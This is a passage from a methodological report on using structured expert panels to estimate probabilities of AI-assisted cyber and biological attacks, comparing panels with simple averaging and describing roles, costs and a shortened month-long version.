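Now suppose the 20 companies have such good defences that testers would succeed only a tenth of the time whichever view was right. Two successes would then leave all three weights unchanged. This is a real risk because companies that volunteer for such a trial probably have better defences than most.

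*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends checking a test on a model known to have the ability being tested. The panel could similarly have skilled human attackers with a known record attack the same companies. If they also succeed much less often than usual, the companies are unusually hard targets, and the trial is weak evidence about AI.

If the team has no such trial and cannot explain what evidence rules out high transfer, it should keep the branch. Members who merely think high transfer is unlikely should give the branch a correspondingly low weight.

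### Averaging the two fields instead

A cheaper method would be to ask model evaluators and incident responders for the probability separately and average their answers. Suppose the evaluators say 0.60, for the same reason as the proponent, and the responders say 0.10. The table shows how the panel's result differs from the average:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Average the two answers | 0.35 |
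| Correct the evaluators' answer to include getting in | 0.25 |
| Allow for the chance that defences improve | 0.22 |
| Replace the average with the team's weights on three transfer values | 0.185 |

The largest change comes from correcting a misunderstanding, and experts in both fields would accept the correction once someone explained how the test works. Allowing for better defences is probably an improvement too, provided that neither group had already allowed for them. The last step depends on the team's judgment, and the calculation can't show whether 0.185 is closer to the truth than 0.22.

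The panel also leaves a more useful record than the average, from which readers learn only that two professions disagree. A reader who thinks high transfer deserves a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2 can reduce the weight on medium to match and calculate a new mean of about 0.20.

The cost is much higher, however. These are rough guesses at the labour:

| | Panel, person-days | Averaging, person-days |
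|---|---|---|
| TI team | 6 × 25 = 150 | None |
| Resource experts and proponents | 8 × 3 = 24 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Reviewers | 5 × 8 = 40 | None |
| Manager and analyst | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 254 | 15 |

One panel costs the sponsor about as much as estimating 17 nodes by averaging. In a model with many nodes, a panel makes sense only for the few that matter most and on which the two fields disagree.

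Averaging without discussion is also easy to beat. A single discussion like the one in SaferAI's study might well have exposed the mistake about where the test begins. Much of the panel's advantage could therefore come from having the right people question each other, which does not require a separate team of integrators.

### The same roles for a biosecurity node

Now suppose the node is the probability that a small group without specialist training completes one stage of a biological attack with an AI model's help. The panel has the same roles, but they are harder to fill:

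| Role | Cyber panel | Biosecurity panel |
|---|---|---|
| Resource experts | Present tests and case records | Present tests, laboratory trials and what they know of existing barriers; they have almost no cases |
| Proponents | Argue over whether test scores carry over | Argue over whether explanations from a model can replace practised skill |
| TI team | Members from two fields | Members from machine learning and several biological specialities, all cleared to see restricted material |
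| Reviewers | Outsiders chosen for expertise | Outsiders chosen for expertise and clearance |
| Access officer | Possibly needed for unpatched software flaws | Decides who may see what, but has no say over the weights |

The access officer is not a SSHAC role, but someone has to control dangerous material. An officer who could also influence the weights might hide evidence against a favoured view, so the reviewers should see everything the officer withholds from others.

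Sparse evidence makes the weights harder to justify. Anterola and colleagues note that most existing tests measure what a model knows or can explain, and that researchers have no agreed way to test what AI adds at the later, practical stages. A cyber panel can commission attacks on consenting companies, whereas a biosecurity panel can commission trials of harmless laboratory work but must then judge how much those trials reveal about the real task.

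Suppose the team assigns weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The mean is 0.024, and the highest branch accounts for 82% of it. Moving half of that branch's weight to the middle branch lowers the mean to 0.015. In the cyber panel, 20 trial attacks could almost eliminate a branch, but here a change in weight that large may depend on which argument the team found more convincing.

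**When few experts are eligible**, some people have to fill more than one role. Suppose 30 people have the necessary knowledge and clearance, and 20 are available. A panel the size of the cyber one needs 19 people: six integrators, eight resource experts and proponents, and five reviewers. That leaves one person for a second panel, so nobody could repeat the study with different people. The sponsor could use a smaller panel and let some people serve as both resource experts and proponents. It should protect the reviewers' independence first, because outsiders who cannot see the evidence depend on the reviewers.

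At least one integrator should come from machine learning, even though the shortage may also tempt the sponsor to fill every seat with biologists. That integrator would ask what the tests measured and how much the model's tools helped it.

**Restricted material** limits who can challenge the experts. In the cyber example, the useful question came from someone in the other field. If only the biologists may see the details of a test, the machine learning members cannot ask that kind of question. The access officer could first give them a description of how the test worked, with the dangerous content removed, and then decide whether they need more.

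The project plan should also let the team decline to give a single number, as Anterola and colleagues did for biological misuse. The team could instead give a wide range and name the trial that would narrow it most. If the contract requires a single number, the team will probably supply one even if the evidence doesn't support it.

### A version that takes a few weeks

A sponsor who has a month could use a much smaller group: three integrators, with at least one from each field, three reviewers, and six outside experts who each give about a day. If each integrator spends 12 days and each reviewer spends three, the total is 51 person-days, a fifth of the full panel's time.

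This resembles a Level 2 study with one added workshop, which resource experts and proponents attend together. The month might go as follows:

1. **Week 1.** The integrators write the table of definitions and send it to the reviewers. They collect the main papers, test results and case records, then build a rough tree to find out which branches matter most.
2. **Week 2.** The integrators interview the outside experts one at a time. Each expert privately gives a probability, the reasons for it and what they think the tests measured. The integrators write up each interview, and the expert corrects the record.
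3. **Week 3.** Everyone meets for a day. The resource experts explain the tests and the records, two proponents argue opposite sides, and people from each field question the other. The outside experts then privately revise their probabilities.
4. **Week 4.** The integrators set the weights, calculate the result and write down why they included or excluded each view. The reviewers question them before they finish, and the report states which new evidence would make the estimate out of date.

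The private estimates show whether the meeting changed anyone's mind. The integrators can also compare their result with a simple average of the experts' answers. If the two are close, the sponsor may use averaging for the next node.

A language model could help in the first week by listing objections the integrators might have missed, but using one to set the weights would be harder to justify. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests panels of simulated experts on questions with known answers, such as how often AI agents solve tasks in three cybersecurity benchmarks. Success on those questions would show that the simulated experts can predict test scores, but the integrators need to know how test scores relate to real attacks.

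If the team has only a week, it should keep the definitions and the meeting between experts from the two fields, but replace the tree with a range and a page of reasons. It should also keep one reviewer who took no part in the estimate, because three people who have just agreed on a number are unlikely to notice assumptions they all share.
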